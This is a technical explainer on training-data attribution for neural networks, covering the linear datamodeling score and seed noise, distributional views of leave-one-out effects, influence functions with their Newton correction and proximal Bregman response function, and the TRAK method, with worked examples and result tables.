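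Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it out. They train at least two models per subset and estimate R from the spread among models trained on the same subset. Subtracting R/m from the variance of the averaged outputs gives an estimate of D, which they use to calculate what the correlation would have been without seed noise. The same estimates can predict the result of a test with five models per subset. Using two models per subset, they matched the accuracy of the ordinary five-model test with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

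Using few subsets also lowers the LDS. A rank correlation computed from M subsets is on average too close to zero, by a fraction of about 1/(M + 1) if the true correlation is modest and the data are roughly normal. This bias is about 1% for 100 subsets but 20% for four. After correcting for it, Vary and colleagues estimated TRAK's score on CIFAR-10 from four subsets with a typical error of 3.2%, although they used 40 models per subset and averaged over 2,000 queries.

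The other source of noise is the attribution method itself, because its scores depend on which trained model it uses. Averaging scores over several models reduces this noise and raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large ensemble to within 0.008 from two of its members.

### Treating each effect as a distribution

The corrections above treat variation caused by the seed as noise. Others have argued that an attribution method should also describe this variation.

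Nguyen and colleagues took a Bayesian view, in which a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models and each training run draws one model from it. The leave-one-out effect is then also random, with a mean and a spread. They used two very small datasets to study every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained from ten seeds with and without each training image and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. Then they tested whether each image's average effect was distinguishable from zero.

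Even with actual retraining, the effect of removing training data was usually not statistically reliable. The p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10 when the initialisation varied. With the initialisation fixed and only the batches varying, the average on the digits fell to 0.025, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise there. For a pretrained vision transformer, the average was 0.786 even with the initialisation fixed, and almost no pairs had a reliable effect.

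These p-values are only a rough guide. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, so averages of 0.7 or 0.8 suggest something is wrong with the test. It wrongly treats the 2,500 pairwise differences between two sets of 50 models as independent. Still, the main finding fits with the size of leave-one-out effects, which are small compared with seed noise for most pairs.

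Nguyen and colleagues also compared the average effects of retraining with the average estimates from influence functions and two simpler gradient methods. In their main example, the estimates did not correlate with the retraining effects. Among pairs with a statistically significant effect, the correlation was higher but still weak. They concluded that these methods capture a small local change to a finished model, while leaving an example out from the start changes the whole training run. They advise trusting attribution scores only for pairs whose effect is consistent across seeds, and finding those pairs requires retraining.

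Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic. They also treat the outcome of training as a distribution, and define the task as predicting how that distribution changes when data is removed. Measures of the change include the shift in the mean output (which the LDS uses), the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

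They argue that influence functions already do this, even though the usual derivation doesn't include randomness. The classical formula uses the gradients and curvature at the end of training to calculate the derivative with respect to an example's weight. It assumes that the loss has a single best solution, but neural networks have many, and the seed affects which one a training run finds.

Their main theorem starts from a different calculation, which follows the derivative through every step of training. They prove that if the step size shrinks in the right way and training settles at a local minimum, this derivative converges to the classical formula evaluated at that minimum, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The result holds even if the loss has several minima. So to simulate removing an example, one can train many models on the full data and shift the parameters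 of each by its own influence estimate. The shifted models should resemble a sample of models trained without the example, even if none matches the model that retraining with its own seed would have produced.

A second theorem reaches a similar conclusion without following the training steps. It assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-loss parameters are the most likely, and takes the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss. When an example's weight changes by a small enough amount, this distribution changes too, and of all the smooth ways to shift the models, the shift given by influence functions brings them closest to the new distribution.

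Both theorems require several technical conditions, including that the removed example's gradient has no component in the flat directions at a minimum. They also concern very small changes in the weight given to training examples, so they don't guarantee an accurate prediction when an example, or half of the dataset, is removed completely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the first theorem on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The formula's results had a correlation of about 0.9 with the derivative late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little. This confirms that the formula approximates the derivative in that setting, but not that it predicts the results of retraining.

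Their leave-one-out experiment does compare predictions with retraining. Using 500 seeds, they trained a network to predict concrete strength, both on the full data and with each of four examples removed in turn, and predicted the effect of each removal by differentiating through training. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero for individual models but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out prediction is "not broken, just noisy". This noise may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found so little agreement with only ten seeds. But the correlation covers only four training examples and a single query. The experiment also tested differentiation through the whole run, not the classical formula, so it doesn't show whether the methods Nguyen and colleagues studied would do as well with more seeds.

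Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the classical approach by using it to improve a training set. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images whose removal should reduce the validation loss. In one version, each model had its own list of images and was retrained with its original seed. In the other, all ten models shared a list based on their average scores. Both versions improved test accuracy, and the shared list improved it more on average. If influence functions perfectly predicted how removing images changes a single model, the individual lists should have done at least as well. This is evidence that influence functions are better at predicting the average change across training runs, but the shared list also combined ten noisy estimates, which would help predict either kind of change.

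Measuring more than the change in the mean output can change which data seems important. Using two small datasets, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random subsets, each 10% of the training data, and trained 50 models without each one. They ranked the subsets by their effect on the output. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on one dataset and 54% on the other. The overlap between mean and variance was 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. Of the methods they tested, only differentiating through training predicted the changes in variance well.

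They recommend replacing the standard LDS with a version based on Wasserstein distance, which also penalises predictions of the wrong size. This takes almost no extra computation if the tester has already retrained with many seeds on each subset, but five seeds are too few to estimate a distribution well. Their benchmark used 50 seeds and small networks. In their demonstration on an image generator, they ranked training images but did not retrain to check the result.

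### Reading a reported score

Published LDS scores for the same method can differ a lot. In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, EK-FAC scored 0.26 with a single saved model. Vary and colleagues got 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText-2, but they averaged the method's scores over ten trained models and the true outputs over five seeds. Before comparing two LDS results, it helps to check how many models and seeds each one averaged over.

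Removing only a small fraction of the data suits methods based on derivatives, because the prediction doesn't have to extend far from the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom's method scored lower as they increased the fraction removed from 1% to 20%. But small removals also lower the noise ceiling for the average target.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) depends on how many retrained models are averaged for each subset and how many models are averaged to produce the attribution scores. Increasing either number raises the LDS without improving the underlying method.

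The meaning of a score depends on whether the test used the average target or the single-model target. On CIFAR-10 with five seeds, a score of 0.7 might be close to the ceiling for the average target. The single-model target has no seed noise because the seed is fixed, so the same score would reflect real prediction error.

Li and colleagues' experiment showed that the loss and a raw class score can rank the training examples differently, so it matters which output a method predicts. The details of the model can matter too. For their QNLI test, Park and colleagues removed a function near the end of BERT that made its outputs level off at extreme values, and this raised the LDS.

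## Influence functions: estimating a removal with a derivative

An influence function predicts how a model's output would change if some training data were removed. It uses the slope of the output with respect to that data's weight, taken at full weight, so it needs only one trained model. Statisticians developed the idea to find observations that distort a fitted model. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) traces the related leave-one-out formulas back to Hampel (1974), Pregibon (1981) and Cook and Weisberg (1982).

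### Deriving the formula

Let θ*(w) be the parameters that minimise the weighted training loss Σ wⱼL(zⱼ, θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

Σⱼ wⱼ ∇L(zⱼ, θ*(w)) = 0.

If wᵢ changes slightly, the parameters must move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to wᵢ gives one term for the changed weight and one for the moving parameters:

gᵢ + H · dθ*/dwᵢ = 0.

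Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at the trained parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The Hessian describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for the derivative gives

dθ*/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

The gradient gᵢ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far the parameters move. They move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

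The chain rule then gives the attribution score for a model output φ:

τᵢ = ∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

The first-order expansion around the full training set is

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ τᵢ(wᵢ − 1).

Removing example i lowers wᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is −τᵢ. Koh and Liang use the same sign, but they average the loss over n examples instead of summing it, so they divide the influence by n to predict the effect of a removal. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines influence as the effect of dropping the example, so its formula has no minus sign.

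### A line through three points

Suppose we fit the line y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), using half the squared error as the loss. The Hessian is the sum of the squared x values, which is 14, and the best slope is 13/14, or 0.929.

At the point (3, 2), this line is too high by 0.786, so the gradient of that point's loss is 3 × 0.786 = 2.357. The derivative therefore predicts that removing the point will raise θ by 2.357/14 = 0.168. Refitting to the other two points gives θ = 1.4, an increase of 0.471.

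| Point removed | Actual change in θ | Derivative's prediction | Leverage | Prediction ÷ (1 − leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.005 | −0.005 | 1/14 | −0.005 |
| (2, 3) | −0.229 | −0.163 | 4/14 | −0.229 |
| (3, 2) | +0.471 | +0.168 | 9/14 | +0.471 |

The derivative ranks the three changes correctly but gets two of the sizes wrong. It gives almost equal effects for (2, 3) and (3, 2), although removing (3, 2) moves the slope twice as far as removing (2, 3). The ranking can also be wrong. If the third point were (3, 2.5), the derivative would give a slightly larger effect for (2, 3) than for (3, 2.5) (0.133 against 0.130, ignoring sign), while the actual changes would be 0.186 and 0.364.

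### The one-step Newton estimate

The last two columns of the table correct the error. The derivative divides by the full curvature of 14, but 9 of that comes from the point being removed, so the correct divisor is the remaining 5.

The same correction works with many parameters. At θ*, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the gradient of the loss without example i is −gᵢ. The Hessian of that loss is H − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is example i's own contribution. Newton's method replaces the loss with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature, then jumps to the bottom of the quadratic. One such jump changes the parameters by

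(H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ,

compared with H⁻¹gᵢ for the influence function. In linear and logistic regression, Hᵢ has the simple form cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the example's input and cᵢ is a number. A standard matrix identity then reduces the Newton estimate to

H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = cᵢ xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

The quantity hᵢ is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in its own direction. The value of cᵢ is 1 for the least-squares line and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for logistic regression, where pᵢ is the predicted probability.

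The corrected predictions in the table are exact because squared error is quadratic in θ, so one Newton step reaches the new minimum. The average of 1, 2 and 6 from earlier is also a least-squares fit. Each number has a leverage of 1/3, and dividing the predicted change of −1 by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 gives the true change of −1.5. For other losses, the step is accurate if the curvature changes little along it. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves a version of this whose conditions need to hold only near the step. It also shows that when the Newton error is small, most of the influence function's error is its distance from the Newton estimate.

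In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With many examples per parameter, the correction hardly matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins studied models with nearly as many parameters as examples, or more. They trained logistic regressions on fixed features from five image, email and audio datasets, one of which had 1,800 images and 2,048 features. They then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the models.

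Influence functions usually underestimated the change, while predictions that included the leverage correction were close to the true values. The two estimates were similar when there were far more examples than features, or when strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) contributed most of the curvature. An earlier paper, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), also found that influence estimates for groups correlated highly with the actual effects but were consistently too small.

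### Applying influence functions to neural networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided this by computing only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector:

s = H⁻¹∇φ(θ*).

This step is needed once per query. The score for each training example is then minus the dot product of s and gᵢ, which takes little compute once the gradient is available.

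To find s, they used the fact that software can multiply the Hessian of one example's loss by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without building the matrix. They tried two methods, the first of which was conjugate gradients. It finds s as the value of t that minimises ½tᵀHt − tᵀ∇φ, improving a guess for t step by step. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

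A stochastic method, later known as LiSSA, uses one random training example per step. It starts with u₀ = ∇φ and repeats

uₖ₊₁ = ∇φ + (I − Hᵣ)uₖ,

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵣ is the Hessian of the loss on the randomly chosen example. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. The user must first scale the loss so that no curvature is greater than 1. Directions with little curvature converge slowly, and stopping early shrinks the estimate in those directions.

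Koh and Liang first tested a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST to sort handwritten digits into ten classes. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The stochastic method was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, a total of 50,000 draws, which is fewer than the number of training images.

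They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curved downward in some directions. They added 0.01 to every eigenvalue, a fix called damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

That result is encouraging but limited, because the network was tiny and the "retraining" continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch. Selecting the examples with the largest estimates also makes agreement easier to detect, because their effects vary more.

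### Which assumptions deep networks break

The derivation requires several things of the loss and the trained model, and deep networks satisfy few of them.

| Assumption | Why the method needs it | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unique minimum | Retraining must end at the minimum that the formula follows | Have many minima |
| Convergence | The training gradient must be zero | Usually stop training earlier |
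| Invertible curvature | H⁻¹ must exist, and H must describe a minimum | Often have flat or downward-curving directions |
| Small change | A straight line must stay accurate down to weight 0 | May respond nonlinearly, especially to large removals |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the formula remains valid at any strict local minimum, even if it isn't the only minimum, and predicts how that minimum will move. But the formula can't predict which minimum retraining from a new starting point will reach.

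Stopping training early is less damaging if only the ranking of examples matters. Koh and Liang showed that a Newton step from an unconverged model is approximately the sum of a response to the leftover gradient, which is the same whichever example is removed, and the influence term for the removed example. The shared response cancels in comparisons between examples, but not in a comparison of the estimate with the full change caused by further training.

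Damping replaces the Hessian H with H + λI, where λ is a small positive number, to make it invertible. This changes the estimate most in flat directions. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, a λ of 0.01 shrinks the predicted movement about a hundredfold. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

The formula also assumes that the loss has second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they computed the estimates with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation with retraining was 0.95. Networks with piecewise-linear activations have similar corners.

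### Tests on larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the method on progressively larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They chose the test example with the highest loss, then compared estimated and actual effects for the top sixth of the training examples. To measure the actual effect of each example, they trained on the full dataset for 60,000 steps, then for another 7,500 without that example.

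With weight decay, which penalises large parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.508 even after damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian instead of computing it exactly made little difference, so solver error was not the main problem here.

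The experiments on larger image networks used two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For the 40 most influential training images, the experiments compared estimates with the results of further training, which stopped after 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
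|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Agreement tends to fall as the networks get deeper. But each number in the table comes from one test image and 40 removals. Two unrelated rankings of 40 removals would typically have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative, so small differences in the table mean little. Weight decay didn't consistently improve agreement. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

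Agreement also depended on which training examples were removed. On the small MNIST network, the estimates matched retraining well for the most influential images and much worse for images near the 30th percentile of influence. Even among the most influential images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

Their largest test used a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. For two test images, they removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data). The correlations were below 0.15. However, training for two more epochs with every image included changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. This change could easily hide the effect of removing a single image, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the influence estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence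 Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the metrics and procedures behind such tests, starting from cases that meet the convexity assumption.

### Where the gap to retraining comes from

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the disagreement into five parts. They began with actual retraining from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate:

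1. **Warm-start gap.** Start from the trained parameters instead of the original initialisation. With many minima, the two can end in different places.
2. **Proximity gap.** Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. This has the same effect as damping.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** Replace the training loss with one that the current model already minimises. This removes the effect of simply training for longer.
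4. **Linearisation error.** Replace the response to the removal with a straight-line approximation.
5. **Solver error.** Compute the inverse-Hessian product approximately, using LiSSA.

For each network, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and trained a model at every stage. They measured each part as the average distance between the models' outputs before and after the change.

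| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

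The sizes can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the models have different kinds of output. The parts can point in different directions, so their sum is only an upper limit on the total gap. In the neural networks, linearisation and solver error are small compared with the other three parts. A better solver would therefore bring these estimates only slightly closer to retraining.

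The relative size of each part of the gap depends on the setting. Weight decay reduced every part. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing more data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap. The gap had no strong relationship with depth, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found.

### The proximal Bregman response function

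The model reached after the first three changes is the target that damped influence functions approximate. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a trained model with parameters θˢ and a training example z, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ D(model output at θ, model output at θˢ, on example j) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. With the usual classification loss, minimising D is equivalent to training on the model's own earlier predictions instead of the true labels. The second term favours a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises changes to the parameters. The PBRF is therefore what results from raising the model's loss on the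 removed example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values.

Without the second term, θˢ already minimises this objective, even if training stopped early. Influence functions can therefore approximate the PBRF without assuming convergence. On a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared estimated changes in test loss with the changes from retraining and from the PBRF, again using 20 removals per network. The rank correlations were:

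| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from θˢ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

None of the correlations with retraining from scratch is distinguishable from zero. Basu and colleagues reported similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or continued from the trained parameters, but the warm-start gaps here suggest that this doesn't hold in general.

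### Is the PBRF useful to someone who wants the retraining effect?

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not the effect of retraining without the removed data, as people usually assume. But someone choosing data for the next training run needs to predict the effect of retraining. For them, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps are all prediction errors, and agreement with the PBRF doesn't reduce them.

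The non-convergence gap is a partial exception, because some of it comes from an unfair comparison. Suppose we fit the three-point line by gradient descent with very small steps, starting at θ = 0 and stopping early at θ = 0.5. Without (3, 2), we could train for the same number of steps or continue until convergence:

| Method | θ without (3, 2) |
|---|---|
| Rerun from θ = 0 for the same number of steps | 0.338 |
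| Influence function at θ = 0.5 | 0.393 |
| PBRF with no damping | 0.200 |
| Further training until convergence | 1.400 |

With training until convergence, removing the point appears to raise θ by 0.9, but most of that increase comes from the extra training and the different stopping point. In a rerun of the same length, removing the point lowers θ. The influence function and the PBRF both correctly predict a decrease, though neither gives the exact value.

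For a fairer comparison on real networks, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the example, and used the difference as the example's effect. On four small datasets, influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with this difference, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 when they used only the run without the example. The estimates therefore contain information about a removal late in training, which is more relevant to someone planning to adjust an existing model than to someone planning to train a new one.

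Influence functions can also be useful when the task needs only a shortlist of training examples. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after altering the data so that the training set had only four children, three of whom were readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much estimated influence as the next patients. A developer could see the problem without an exact effect size and check the explanation with a single retraining. That model was a logistic regression, for which the assumptions hold much better than for neural networks, but Bae and colleagues found that both influence functions and the PBRF helped locate mislabeled digits for a neural network.

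Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch only once per removed example, so influence functions might still correlate with the average result over many retrainings, despite the near-zero correlations they found. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did find some agreement by averaging over many runs, though they estimated the effect of removal by differentiating through training.

Despite these failures, a derivative can predict the effect of a removal accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom computed the exact derivative of a training run with respect to the data weights, without assuming that training had converged. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained with the same seed, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Both approaches extrapolate linearly from weight 1 to weight 0, so for removals of this size,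 most of the error in the earlier methods comes from estimating the slope.

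## TRAK: treating a network as a small logistic regression on its gradients

Influence functions predict the effects of removing training data well for logistic regression but badly for many deep networks. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces a trained network with a logistic regression that behaves like it near the trained parameters, then applies the classical influence formula to that regression. It repeats this for several networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and averages the results. TRAK stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, where the "after kernel" is the table of inner products between the examples' gradients after training.

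### From a network to a linear model

Consider a network that chooses between two classes. Its raw output f(z; θ) is a complicated function of the parameters θ, but close to the trained parameters θ* a straight line may be a good approximation:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

After training, the gradient ∇f(z; θ*) is a fixed list of numbers, one for each parameter. We call this list uᵢ when z is training example i. It is the gradient of the output, whereas the influence function used the gradient of the loss. The approximate output for example i is uᵢᵀθ plus a constant. This is a linear model whose input is the gradient instead of the picture. Fitting a linear model with the usual classification loss is logistic regression, so the trained parameters approximately solve a logistic regression on the gradients.

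The linear approximation may fail far from θ*, and retraining from scratch on half the data can produce parameters far from it. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation but expect the approximation to keep working for larger networks, partly because similar approximations describe the fine-tuning of language models well.

TRAK linearises only the model's output and keeps the exact loss function. Linearising the loss itself works badly, because the loss is a strongly curved function of the output.

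### Why the log-odds reduce many classes to one question

Logistic regression decides between two classes, but an ImageNet classifier has 1,000. Splitting the task into two-class problems would take on the order of 1,000², or a million, of them. Park and colleagues avoid this by linearising the log-odds of the correct class, whose probability is p:

f = log(p / (1 − p)).

Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so the usual training loss becomes

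−log p = log(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

The right-hand side is the loss of a two-class logistic regression on an example whose label is "yes". For instance, if p is 0.8, f is log 4, or about 1.386, and both sides equal 0.223. This reduces the many-class problem to the yes-or-no question of whether the answer is the correct class, so the other 999 classes matter only through their total probability, 1 − p.

This rewriting is exact, so the linear approximation of f is still the only approximation. It requires knowing the correct class for both the query and the training examples. It extends to language models, where predicting a hidden word means choosing among all the words in the vocabulary. TRAK adds up the log-odds over the hidden words.

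### Shrinking the gradients

A logistic regression on the full gradients would run into the same problem as influence functions, a matrix too large to store. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution:

vᵢ = Pᵀuᵢ.

The shortened gradient vᵢ has k entries. Park and colleagues set k to 4,000 for QNLI and CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10), 15,000 for ImageNet, and 20,000 for CIFAR-10.

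A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss from 1984 shows that random projection roughly preserves the inner products between vectors, apart from a common scale. Park and colleagues argue that inner products are all the method needs. If gradient descent trains the linear model in very small steps, the output for a query with gradient u changes at the rate

df/dt = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) uᵢᵀu,

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct class for training example i. The gradients enter this equation only through their inner products, so a projection that preserves them also roughly preserves the course of training.

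For a network with 300 million parameters and a k of 1,024, storing the projection matrix P would require more than a terabyte. The TRAK software instead generates the random entries on the GPU as it needs them, which made it more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks.

### The score from one model

The Newton estimate from the previous section now gives the effect of removing an example from this small logistic regression. Park and colleagues leave out two parts of it, because they made little difference in their tests: the leverage correction, and the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) that weight each example's contribution to the curvature. The remaining formula is

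τᵢ = vᵀ (VᵀV)⁻¹ vᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where v is the query's projected gradient and V is a matrix with one row for each training example's projected gradient.

Suppose that k is 1, so each projected gradient is a single number. The query has 1, and three training examples have 1, 2 and −1. VᵀV is then 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. If the network gives the correct classes of the three examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the scores are

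- 1 × 1 × 0.1 / 6 = 0.017,
- 1 × 2 × 0.4 / 6 = 0.133, and
- 1 × (−1) × 0.2 / 6 = −0.033.

The second example has the highest score because its gradient is large and the network's predicted probability for its correct label is still well below 1. The third has a negative score because training on it moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the network's output on the query.

Since −(1 − pᵢ)uᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, the formula is an influence function with VᵀV in place of the Hessian. VᵀV can't have negative eigenvalues, so TRAK doesn't need damping.

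The missing leverage correction can be substantial. With 20,000 projected dimensions and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average leverage is 0.4, so the correction would divide a typical score by about 0.6. If most examples have similar leverages, omitting the correction changes the sizes of the scores but hardly changes their order, and the LDS doesn't measure size. This is one reason to treat TRAK scores as a ranking rather than as predicted effects.

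### Averaging and thresholding

The scores from one network reflect its random seed as well as its data. TRAK therefore trains M networks on different random subsets (usually halves) of the training set, gives each its own random projection, and combines them:

τᵢ = [average over networks of vᵀ(VᵀV)⁻¹vᵢ] × [average over networks of (1 − pᵢ)].

The average has to come after the inner products, because the gradients of two separately trained networks refer to different parameters and different projections.

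Training each network on a random half of the data brings TRAK closer to what a datamodel estimates. Feldman and Zhang's difference in means is roughly the leave-one-out effect averaged over many random subsets, and each TRAK network gives an estimate of that effect for one subset. Strictly, the formula applies only to examples the network was trained on, because it estimates the effect of removing them. But Park and colleagues got slightly better results when they used every network to score every example.

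TRAK averages over several trained networks, which suits it to predicting the average effect of removing data across seeds. It scores lower when the target is a single model, where a method must also predict effects specific to one random seed.

The last step is soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets scores within λ of zero to zero. Like the L1 penalty in a datamodel, it reflects the guess that most training examples don't matter for a given query. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-2 or QNLI, which have only two classes. Park and colleagues suggest that with more classes, each prediction depends on fewer examples. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 nonzero scores per query, which is below the average of 1,300 training images per class.

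### Agreement with retraining

Park and colleagues tested TRAK with the LDS protocol described earlier. They used small residual networks for the image datasets and fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 QNLI examples.

The TRAK paper compares TRAK with datamodels, influence functions and TracIn, a simpler gradient method. TracIn takes the inner product of the training example's loss gradient and the query's loss gradient at several points during training, multiplies each product by the step size and adds up the results. It does not correct for curvature. The table gives the LDS for each method, with the number of trained models used to compute its scores in brackets.

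| Dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.056 (100) | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

TRAK scores highest in every row, by a large margin over the other two gradient methods. However, Park and colleagues computed influence functions only for the last layer of each network, because the solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. They also tested influence functions on only 50 to 100 queries. The comparison doesn't show whether TRAK would also beat other versions of influence functions.

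Seed noise accounts for part of the difference in TRAK's scores between datasets. If Park and colleagues' networks were as noisy as those that Vary and colleagues measured, TRAK's correlation with the expected output would be about 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on QNLI. These values are much closer to each other than the raw scores are, but still far from 1.

All of these tests removed half of the data. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues also checked the same TRAK scores against models trained on 75% of the data. TRAK predicted mostly the same queries well at both fractions. The LDS was lower overall at 75%, but they trained only one model per subset there, so some of the drop is noise.

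### Which datamodels TRAK matches

Park and colleagues report that TRAK is 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably effective methods, and that it performs comparably to datamodels with a computational footprint more than 100 times smaller on average. Their timings on a single A100 chip support this for the datamodels in the table:

| Dataset | TRAK, minutes | Datamodels, minutes | Ratio of times | Ratio of model counts |
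|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 3 | 500 | 167 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2,500 | 125 | 250 |
| QNLI | 640 | 176,000 | 275 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | 2,920 | 525,000 | 180 | 300 |

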